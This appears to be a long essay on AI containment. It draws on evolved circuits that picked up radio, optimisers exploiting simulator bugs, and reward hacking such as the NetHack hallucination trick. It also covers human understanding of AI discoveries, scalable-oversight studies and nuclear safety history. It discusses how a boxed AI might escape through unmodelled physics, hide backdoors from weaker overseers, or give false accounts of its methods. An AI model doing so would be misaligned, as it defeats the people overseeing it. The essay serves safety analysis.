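*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Paul Layzell had built a board on which software could connect ten transistors in any arrangement through electronic switches. The circuit had to produce a steady 25-kilohertz wave, again without capacitors. Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

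Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. On an oscilloscope, the researchers saw a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the board worked as an aerial, and the very high resistance of an open switch made the circuit sensitive to faint signals. Each test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the radio waves were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

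Other circuits depended on different equipment in the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filters on the mains, but apparently a tiny disturbance still got through. A designer can therefore choose the right kind of barrier and still misjudge how small an effect it has to block.

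In Bostrom's example, an AI turns its processor into a radio transmitter, whereas in this experiment transistors that nobody had chosen for the purpose became part of a receiver. People who try to box an AI by restricting what it can sense might therefore list its cameras and microphones but overlook wiring that could also pick up signals.

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce a new sensor in this way. A programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences can affect the simulated circuit, and leaves out those that seem irrelevant. A simulation of the board without the neighbouring computers could not have produced a circuit that picked up their signals. The world model behind a safety proof has the same limitation.

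These effects also occur in newer equipment. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), researchers evolved networks of logic gates on a newer programmable chip, again without a clock. The same digital input did not produce exactly the same voltages each time, and the researchers thought a simulation was unlikely to capture the details of the hardware. Security researchers have also found that hardware isolated in its logical design can still leak information or physically interfere with its neighbours.

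### Loopholes in simulated physics

Optimisers have also exploited errors in simulated worlds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and virtual creatures by methods like Thompson's.

In the 1990s Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator used the Euler method, which moves everything forward in short steps of time and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well for slow movements, but the errors grow quickly for fast ones. For a weight on a spring, for example, the simplest version of the method multiplies the energy at each step by

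1 + (ωΔt)²,

where ω measures how fast the weight vibrates and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step, which is easy to overlook. If it is 0.5, the energy grows by 25% per step. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from nothing and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. A good program had to stop the plane without putting too much force on it or the pilot. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, which made him suspicious. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the memory set aside for it and rolled over to zero, so the simulator treated the landing as perfectly gentle.

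William Punch worked with physicists to search for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy, using a well-tested formula for the forces between the atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible but had a very low energy according to the formula. The physicists corrected the formula, and the next search found another arrangement that scored excellently but broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

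In all three cases, people had written every rule of a simulated world far simpler than a server room, yet the rules had consequences they had not worked out. But these loopholes reveal mistakes in software rather than hidden features of nature. A real swimming robot that twitched like Sims's creatures would gain no free energy. Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio are stronger evidence for someone designing a physical box.

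It is also hard to tell how common such surprises are. Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions, and people are unlikely to submit stories about searches that went as expected. The collection shows that optimisers can find unmodelled effects, but not how likely a particular optimiser is to find one in a particular system.

### Modern learning systems

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that collection, covers the learning systems that have since become common. It presents 26 cases, many from before 2025. Most of the systems learned by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

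Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

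Another agent learned to play the video game *Doom* entirely inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, even when a fireball had begun to form. The same movements don't prevent fireballs in the real game. This is a small example of a danger for guaranteed safe AI, because a verifier that used the imitation as its world model would have approved a strategy that fails in the real game.

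More capable searches may find loopholes that weaker ones miss. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, researchers trained an agent using a language model's judgements of progress. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. It was scored as succeeding in 40% of its attempts, but it did this without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mould that made its character hallucinate, so that monsters changed their appearance at random, and the task counted as complete when a monster beside it looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers speculated that their own had explored the game more deeply.

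Researchers trained a system to control the hot plasma in a Swiss fusion reactor by adjusting the reactor's magnetic coils. The system held the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils installed for another purpose. The reactor's physicists were surprised that this worked, and asked the researchers not to do it again because the strain might break the machine. The researchers removed those coils from the system's control, and it then learned to stabilise the plasma without them.

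Engineers already knew that using the coils this way would strain the reactor, but nobody had told the learning system to avoid it. The fix was a form of capability control, but the team made it after watching the system use the coils. With a superintelligence, people might not get the chance to make a fix afterwards.

Dharna and colleagues cite the evolved radio from 2002 as their example of a search that used ambient signals. Their other cases add more evidence about software than about hidden physical effects.

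### From the laboratory to a sealed computer

In the page on uncontainability, Yudkowsky points out that an AI can be hard to predict without being more intelligent than people if it searches options that people find difficult to handle. Thompson's genetic algorithm is an extreme example because it contained no knowledge of electronics. An optimiser can therefore use an effect without knowing it exists, which makes the premise about unmodelled routes more plausible.

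But none of these experiments supports the strongest version of the premise, which relies on unknown laws. Physicists had understood radio waves for about a century when Layzell's circuits picked them up, and other physicists or engineers could have warned him about interference. Thompson's timer is closer to an unknown consequence of known laws, because even specialists with the circuit in front of them could not fully work out how it kept time.

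The experiments are slight evidence against the existence of unknown physical laws that could be put to use. A blind search isn't biased towards effects that appear in textbooks. If ordinary chips offered many effects unknown to science, searches like these should sometimes find them, yet the effects that researchers managed to trace were all familiar. There have been few such experiments, and the identity of Thompson's timer is still uncertain, so this adds only a little to Carroll's case that physicists know the laws governing everyday matter.

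A confined AI would also find it hard to repeat what these searches did. Thompson's search could rearrange the chip's cells freely and run 250,000 tests on the real chip. A program on an ordinary server can choose which instructions to run, but it can't rewire the processor, and the processor's clock hides most of what the transistors do between ticks. Operators can preserve these limits by denying the AI access to reconfigurable chips.

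The search also needed a score that rewarded small improvements. Thompson's earlier version, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. An AI trying to send a signal out of a sealed room would usually get less feedback, because it would not learn whether a faint signal had reached anything. It would do better with effects it could measure from inside, such as small changes in how long its calculations took.

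A superintelligence would not have to search blindly. Anyone who understands radio can think of using a wire as an aerial without running a quarter of a million trials. But Thompson's circuit depended on details of one particular chip that are not in any textbook, and experts who knew the relevant physics could not reproduce its behaviour in a simulation. Even a superintelligence would probably have to measure such details on the chip itself.

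The fragility of the evolved circuits is less reassuring. Thompson's scoring did not reward circuits for working on other chips or over a wider range of temperatures. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and hoped this would produce sturdier circuits. An escape might also need to work only once, on the machine the AI is already running on. Fragility would be a serious obstacle mainly for an AI that had to plan its escape in a simulation and had only one attempt on the real hardware.

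## Whether humans could understand what a superintelligence discovers

Specialists who examined Thompson's circuit never found out for certain how it kept time, but nobody doubted that they could have understood the answer. Some philosophers think there are other truths that people could never understand, however well someone explained them. If a superintelligence used such a truth, its guards could not have prepared for it by learning more science.

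Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, distinguishes questions we can't answer from questions we can't conceive. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had 90 million years ago, but anybody can understand the question. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, can't even form the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether people lack some idea that is just as basic.

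### The case for conceptual closure

In the best-known definition, which the philosopher Colin McGinn gave in 1989, a mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand the theory. He thought human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly divides open questions into problems, which are within human cognitive abilities, and mysteries, which are beyond them. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky expects human minds to have limits too, because humans are also animals.

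Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should leave a species with little more intelligence than it needs. Our ancestors needed enough to live in groups and find food in African forest and savanna. If fully understanding physics requires an ability that didn't help them there, we probably lack it. But particle physics didn't help them either, and people can do it. Wolpert recognises this problem and suggests that tools and culture may have extended the abilities people started with.

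He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if all *n* cases so far have some feature, the chance that the next one has it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Every other species lacks the abilities it would need to understand physical reality fully. If there have been a billion of them, the chance that humans have those abilities is about one in a billion. But the rule ignores what sets humans apart from other species, such as the ability to build telescopes. Someone who applied it a hundred thousand years ago would have concluded just as confidently that humans would never understand prime numbers.

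Wolpert's most interesting argument concerns the form of mathematics. Everything mathematicians have ever proved consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language has the same form, and it evolved for purposes such as boasting after a hunt. Wolpert finds it suspicious that this tool should suit the whole of reality. It may seem to do so only because we can't conceive of what it leaves out.

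However, this argument also applies to computers. A superintelligence on ordinary digital chips would store everything it discovered as a finite string of ones and zeros. If no finite string can capture some part of reality, the AI would miss that part too. Wolpert also describes an infinite hierarchy of imaginary computers, each able to answer questions that the ones below it can't. But a data centre is at the same level as a person with a pencil and unlimited paper. The AI's advantage over people would have to come from something else, such as its speed, memory or stock of ideas.

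### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch draws the opposite conclusion. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls humans "universal explainers", meaning they can understand anything that anyone can explain. He relies partly on Turing's discovery that one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. A person can follow a program's instructions by hand, so in Deutsch's view a faster mind differs from ours only in speed and memory. People can add both with notebooks and machines.

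The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick object that arguments for closure usually consider the brain alone, while scientists also rely on tools and on each other. A student can use a formula to calculate distances in a ten-dimensional space that nobody can picture, and a camera can record ultraviolet light that nobody can see. A large research team can understand a machine that none of its members understands alone.

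Wolpert doubts that this is enough. He suggests that tools have extended people's existing abilities without clearly giving them new kinds of ability. Writing extends memory, and a telescope extends sight. If understanding some truth requires a different kind of thought, extending memory won't provide it. The record of science can't easily settle whether such truths exist, because people would notice only the truths they had managed to grasp.

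Deutsch's argument also has a gap, because a person can run a program without understanding it. Turing's result guarantees that a patient person who carried out a chess program's instructions by hand would reach the same winning move as the computer, but not that she would learn why it wins. Deutsch needs the further claim that people can learn any explanation. The success of science makes this claim plausible, but it has not been proved.

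### Explanations that take too long

Even if Deutsch is right, an explanation could take too long to follow. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to do what a processor performing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in one second.

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) claims that length is not the real obstacle to understanding. Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Cheng argues that if people could describe one completely in readable rules, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written program popular in the 1980s. Expert systems were much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist. But expert systems were weak because people had managed to write only a few thousand rules, and larger sets of rules aren't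 necessarily weak. A language model itself runs on a finite list of arithmetic instructions, which nobody can take in because it is far too long.

Some mathematical results are already too long for one person to take in. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills tens of thousands of pages, and no human has fully understood it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September 2026, a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer could check. The proof was 13 million lines long, and a person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about twelve years to finish it.

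A guard doesn't have years to work out the AI's method. If she understands it only after the AI has escaped, she is too late to stop it. A discovery that people could understand in principle might therefore be as dangerous in practice as one they could not understand at all.

But a guard rarely needs the whole explanation. A short warning can be enough if somebody gives it in time. Recovering a phone's secret key by filming a speaker's power light took signal processing and cryptography, but the phone's owner needs to know only that the light leaks information and that tape will cover it. Likewise, a photographer in 1896 could protect his plates by keeping uranium away from them, without any theory of the nucleus.

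### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In chess, researchers can measure how well people learn ideas that a machine has discovered. AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network still contains many human chess concepts.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers defined a concept as a direction in that space. To find one, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in which the preferred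 line scored higher at every step.

To screen the candidate concepts, the researchers showed examples of each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it, and checked whether that version improved on new examples. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates at this stage. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts about as well as AlphaZero's games could.

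Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They saw only moves, without names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
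| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which drew a black pawn forward, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" once he had seen it.

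The study was small and had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves rather than from learning the particular concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) noted in a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that grandmasters often mentioned that move in the final round but chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

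The result counts against the idea that people can't understand anything a superhuman system discovers. It can't show that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the researchers had already selected concepts that another program could learn. The pupils were also among the best players alive, and they learned from a system whose network the researchers could inspect freely. The system's discoveries all concerned a game whose rules everybody knew.

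### Instruments that worked before anyone understood them

Physicists and engineers have had similar experiences with computer-generated designs. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a search program to design instruments that detect ripples in spacetime. Such an instrument splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms and compares them when they return. The program could arrange lasers, mirrors and other parts in a vast number of ways. In simulation, many of its layouts were more sensitive than the best human designs for next-generation detectors.

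Some of the layouts looked like a mess. One early design added a three-kilometre-long ring in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. The design puzzled experts because it used a forgotten idea. They could understand it once Adhikari's team recognised a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades before and nobody had tried.

In 2024 engineers led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University described an AI system that designs the metal patterns that guide radio waves on wireless chips. The patterns look random, and Sengupta said that people can't really understand them, but some perform better than conventional designs when built and measured. The system also makes mistakes that human designers have to correct. Engineers can use Maxwell's equations, which date from the 1860s, to calculate how waves move through any such pattern. But the calculation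 doesn't give a short explanation of why one pattern works and a slightly different one fails, and such an explanation may not exist.

Both cases involve unknown consequences of known laws. They also differ from an escape because the designers had chosen the goal and could measure whether the result met it. They could test how well the metal pattern amplified a signal without understanding how the pattern worked.

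### Checking mathematics without understanding it

People can sometimes rely on a discovery without understanding it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Quanta Magazine reported that about a third of the results had formal proofs. By late November the repository listed about 42% of the main results as formalised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

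One of the checked results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI and described its central construction as "some alien craziness".

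Yet by that first evening she had identified the construction as a new kind of code with a recursive structure, and suspected a more natural proof might exist. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from bad writing. She complained of irrelevant citations and missing explanations. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that, as a journal editor, he would have put another of the papers "straight into the bin". An editor can fix bad writing, so these complaints are poor evidence that the ideas are beyond human understanding.

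The unchecked manuscripts have fared worse. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

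Lean makes it unnecessary to follow the proof, but somebody still has to understand what it proves. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that, for ten results OpenAI released in August, a reader could check this by examining twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. That saving depends on the statements being clear. When OpenAI announced in October that it had proved the existence of certain quantum field theories, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that he could not tell exactly what the company claimed to have proved.

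The Lean proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but the written one was still wrong.

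They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One written estimate controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A reader who trusted the written explanation because Lean had verified the theorem would be relying on an argument that nobody had checked. An AI's guards could make the same mistake if it gave them a correct answer and a false account of how it got there.

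### Why a physical plan has no proof checker

If people can verify a mathematical proof they don't understand, perhaps they don't need to understand an AI's proposals either, as long as they can verify or test them.

The proof checker Lean can check a proof conclusively because it contains every rule the proof has to obey. But people may not have a complete list of the rules that determine whether a plan for a machine will work in the physical world. Engineers need experiments to detect effects missing from their model, and those experiments show only what happened under the conditions they tried.

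Suppose somebody gives the tenth-century woman a working air conditioner. She can test whether it cools the room without understanding compression. But if it contains ammonia, a common refrigerant, an hour of cool air won't reveal that a leak could poison her, and she has no reason to test for that.

Repeated tests help when later use resembles the tests. If a device works a thousand times without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. But a hostile designer could make the device fail only under conditions that the tests are unlikely to include. If a chip misbehaved only after receiving one particular 64-bit code, testers who tried a billion codes a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Inspecting the circuit would be a better approach, but the testers would need to understand it.

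Testing is still valuable for proposals with limited effects that people can reverse. People can safely try a new chess opening without understanding it. Engineers can do the same with a metal pattern for an amplifier if they make the chip themselves and test it in isolation. Testing works much less well for a virus, or for anything else that spreads before its effects appear. Keepers could refuse all such proposals, but they would lose some useful ones.

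### Weaker judges and silent systems

Another approach is to let AI systems examine each other's claims in front of a weaker judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about short stories they could not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers, and could support them with quotations that a program verified. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

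These judges lacked a fact rather than a concept. They could understand any passage of the story that a debater showed them, and the verified quotations came from a text that neither debater could change. A debate about undiscovered physics would have no such text. The debaters could propose experiments instead, but the judge would have to know which experiment would settle the dispute.

Oversight works less well when the stronger system has something to hide. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often weaker systems could oversee stronger ones in several games. They measured ability with a rating like the one used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead can expect to score about 91%. At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debates, but only about 10% when the stronger system was hiding a backdoor in computer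 code. These are small games with current models, so the figures are weak evidence about a real superintelligence. They do suggest that success at judging arguments doesn't reliably predict success at finding sabotage.

All these methods also assume that the AI submits something for people to judge. An AI that escaped through its own wiring would not have to propose or explain its plan first. Even an AI that did offer explanations could leave things out. For example, it might design a faster circuit board and truthfully explain why it was faster, and people could understand the whole explanation without learning that one of the copper tracks would also work as an aerial.

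Deutsch's claim offers a failsafe less protection than it first seems to. It implies that people could understand the AI's method given the explanation and enough time, but a hostile AI would give them neither. The claim matters more after a failure that people survive. If he is right, they could investigate what happened and build a better barrier. If there are truths they cannot understand, they might see the same escape repeatedly and never learn how to prevent it, although they could still try barriers at random and keep any that worked.

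## How engineers have fared against effects they did not know

People can learn from a failure they survive, and engineers have had to many times. Nuclear engineers in the 1940s and 1950s are a useful test case because they worked at the edge of what physicists knew, the stakes were high, and they left good records.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but it produced 15. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

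A hydrogen bomb fuses two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Tritium is radioactive and awkward to store, so Bravo's designers had the bomb make its own from a solid fuel of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the rarer natural form of lithium, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

Only about 40% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6. In the usual account, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive repeats, the designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 too:

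⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This makes tritium and leaves a slower neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. According to this account, the extra tritium more than doubled the yield.

In *Which Future?* (February 2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test as a case of outstanding scientists missing "a deadly possibility latent in nature". He groups it with asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, whose developers also meant well. He argues that a superintelligence might discover such dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people do, while societies could still respond only as fast as their institutions allow. Nielsen worries mainly about technologies that many people could use, such as engineered viruses, rather than about an AI escaping containment. But if nature holds many undiscovered dangers, some might also defeat a failsafe.

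However, the lithium-7 story is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, call it "false" in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Recent calculations at their laboratory with modern computer codes showed that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield, and a colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with Livermore's own codes.

The designers knew little about lithium-7. One of the first published papers on the reaction came out on the day of the test. It estimated the likelihood of one way of making tritium at 50 millibarns, and by July Los Alamos had an overall estimate of 325. But this ignorance doesn't seem to be why the explosion was so large. Bates and Chadwick suspect other weaknesses in the calculations, perhaps in the formulas for how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, and think the reason may never be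 fully understood.

Bravo therefore shows that experts can be badly wrong, but it is a poor example of a hidden reaction. If Bates and Chadwick's guess is right, the designers had crudely approximated something already in their model, and more measurements could have corrected the approximation without any new idea.

The yield also surprised the people in charge less than popular accounts suggest. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers had calculated an upper limit as high as 15 megatons and radioed it to the test's scientific leaders on 18 February. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff in December to keep aircraft and people far enough away to be safe from a yield above 15 megatons. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the highest prediction at only 8 megatons, but Kunkle and Ristvet cite the original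 message. They think Ogle's caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

But his margin did not protect people on several nearby atolls from fallout, which exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. At the last briefing before the test, the planners had discussed Rongelap atoll and concluded that the winds were too slow to carry fallout there.

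Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have received fallout even if the bomb had had only its expected yield, because the height and shape of the cloud don't depend strongly on yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud nearly as large. So most of the harm came from a forecast to which the planners had added too little margin, although they had allowed for a much bigger explosion than they expected.

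### The Hanford B reactor

At Hanford, in Washington state, engineers added a margin that helped against an effect they hadn't planned for. The B reactor there was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. It started up on 26 September 1944 and mysteriously shut down the next day, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*.

A reactor runs steadily when each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons that cause, on average, exactly one more nucleus to split. If something else absorbs too many of those neutrons, the reaction dies away. At Hanford, xenon-135 stopped the reactor because it absorbs slow neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium does. The reactor had produced radioactive iodine, which turned into xenon over several hours. After the reactor stopped, the xenon itself decayed, and the reactor started up again.

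Earlier reactors had run at too little power for the problem to appear. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, which built the reactor, plotted the readings on logarithmic paper and got a straight line, which suggested radioactive decay. The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* describes how the physicist John Wheeler then proposed xenon as the cause, and Enrico Fermi calculated that a more reactive core could overcome it.

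The engineers could make the core more reactive because they had spare room for fuel. The original design had 1,500 channels for uranium, but DuPont had raised the number to 2,004, the figure the Department of Energy (2020) gives. A member of the DuPont team recalls on the Nuclear Museum website that they added the channels because they feared the reactor would fall short of its intended 250 megawatts. The Los Alamos Daily Post says instead that DuPont's George Graves wanted the room in case of an emergency like the xenon, since Wheeler had warned that products of the reaction might absorb neutrons. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious.

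If the recollection is right, the margin solved a problem it was not meant for. Extra fuel makes up for lost neutrons whatever the cause, just as a train's air brake responds to any loss of pressure. The reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 channels in use, according to Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, so offsetting the xenon took roughly 450 of the 504 extra channels and left few to spare.

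The engineers were also lucky that xenon stopped the reactor instead of speeding it up, which gave them time to think. Knowing about an effect doesn't always prevent an accident. Xenon poisoning was well known by 1986, yet it contributed to the Chernobyl disaster because the operators withdrew most of the control rods to keep a poisoned reactor running.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

People could learn from their mistakes at Castle Bravo and Hanford. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb also faced a question they had to get right the first time. Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

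Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Further calculations also showed no danger, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report that remained secret until 1973.

They calculated a safety factor, the ratio of the energy hot air would lose by giving off radiation to the energy it would gain from fusion. As long as the factor stays above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, and the lowest value they found was about 1.6. They called this "disquieting" in a passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

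The factor of 1.6 is more cautious than it looks beside Bravo's yield, which was about 2.5 times the best prediction. Teller and his colleagues deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than anyone had reason to believe, so their figure is more like the upper limit on Bravo's yield, which held, than like the best prediction.

They had other reasons for confidence. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the bombs then under consideration could not heat the air enough, and even with a much bigger bomb, the hot electrons would lose extra energy by colliding with light. Hundreds of later explosions in the open air, including one of about 50 megatons, did not ignite the atmosphere.

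This case is encouraging for anyone who must design a failsafe without a trial run, because people can get such a question right if they assume the worst about what they haven't measured. But the physicists knew what to calculate because Teller had named the mechanism, and the argument from unknown science is about mechanisms that nobody has named.

### When the safety argument is itself wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for mistakes that nobody has identified. When experts calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, they are really giving the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. The full chance is

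P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A),

where X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is not. The experts' figure is P(X|A), and the second half of the formula is the part they leave out.

Suppose engineers calculate a one in a million chance that a sealed computer will let a signal out. An outsider thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is unsound, and a one in ten chance that a signal will get out if so. Then

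P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001.

The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second half of the formula, so even if the engineers refined their calculation until their own figure was zero, the total would still be about one in ten thousand.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a small number by itself.

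The chance of a serious flaw may be even higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One analysis behind the safety report for an American particle collider used about 30 steps to put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

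The case for the collider's safety relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. Nobody could have observed anything else, because a destroyed planet has no observers. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk when the argument fails.

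If a second, independent argument also has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. But independent arguments are hard to find for a failsafe. A steel wall and a copper cage block different things, but the arguments for both assume the same physics, and an undiscovered effect might pass through both.

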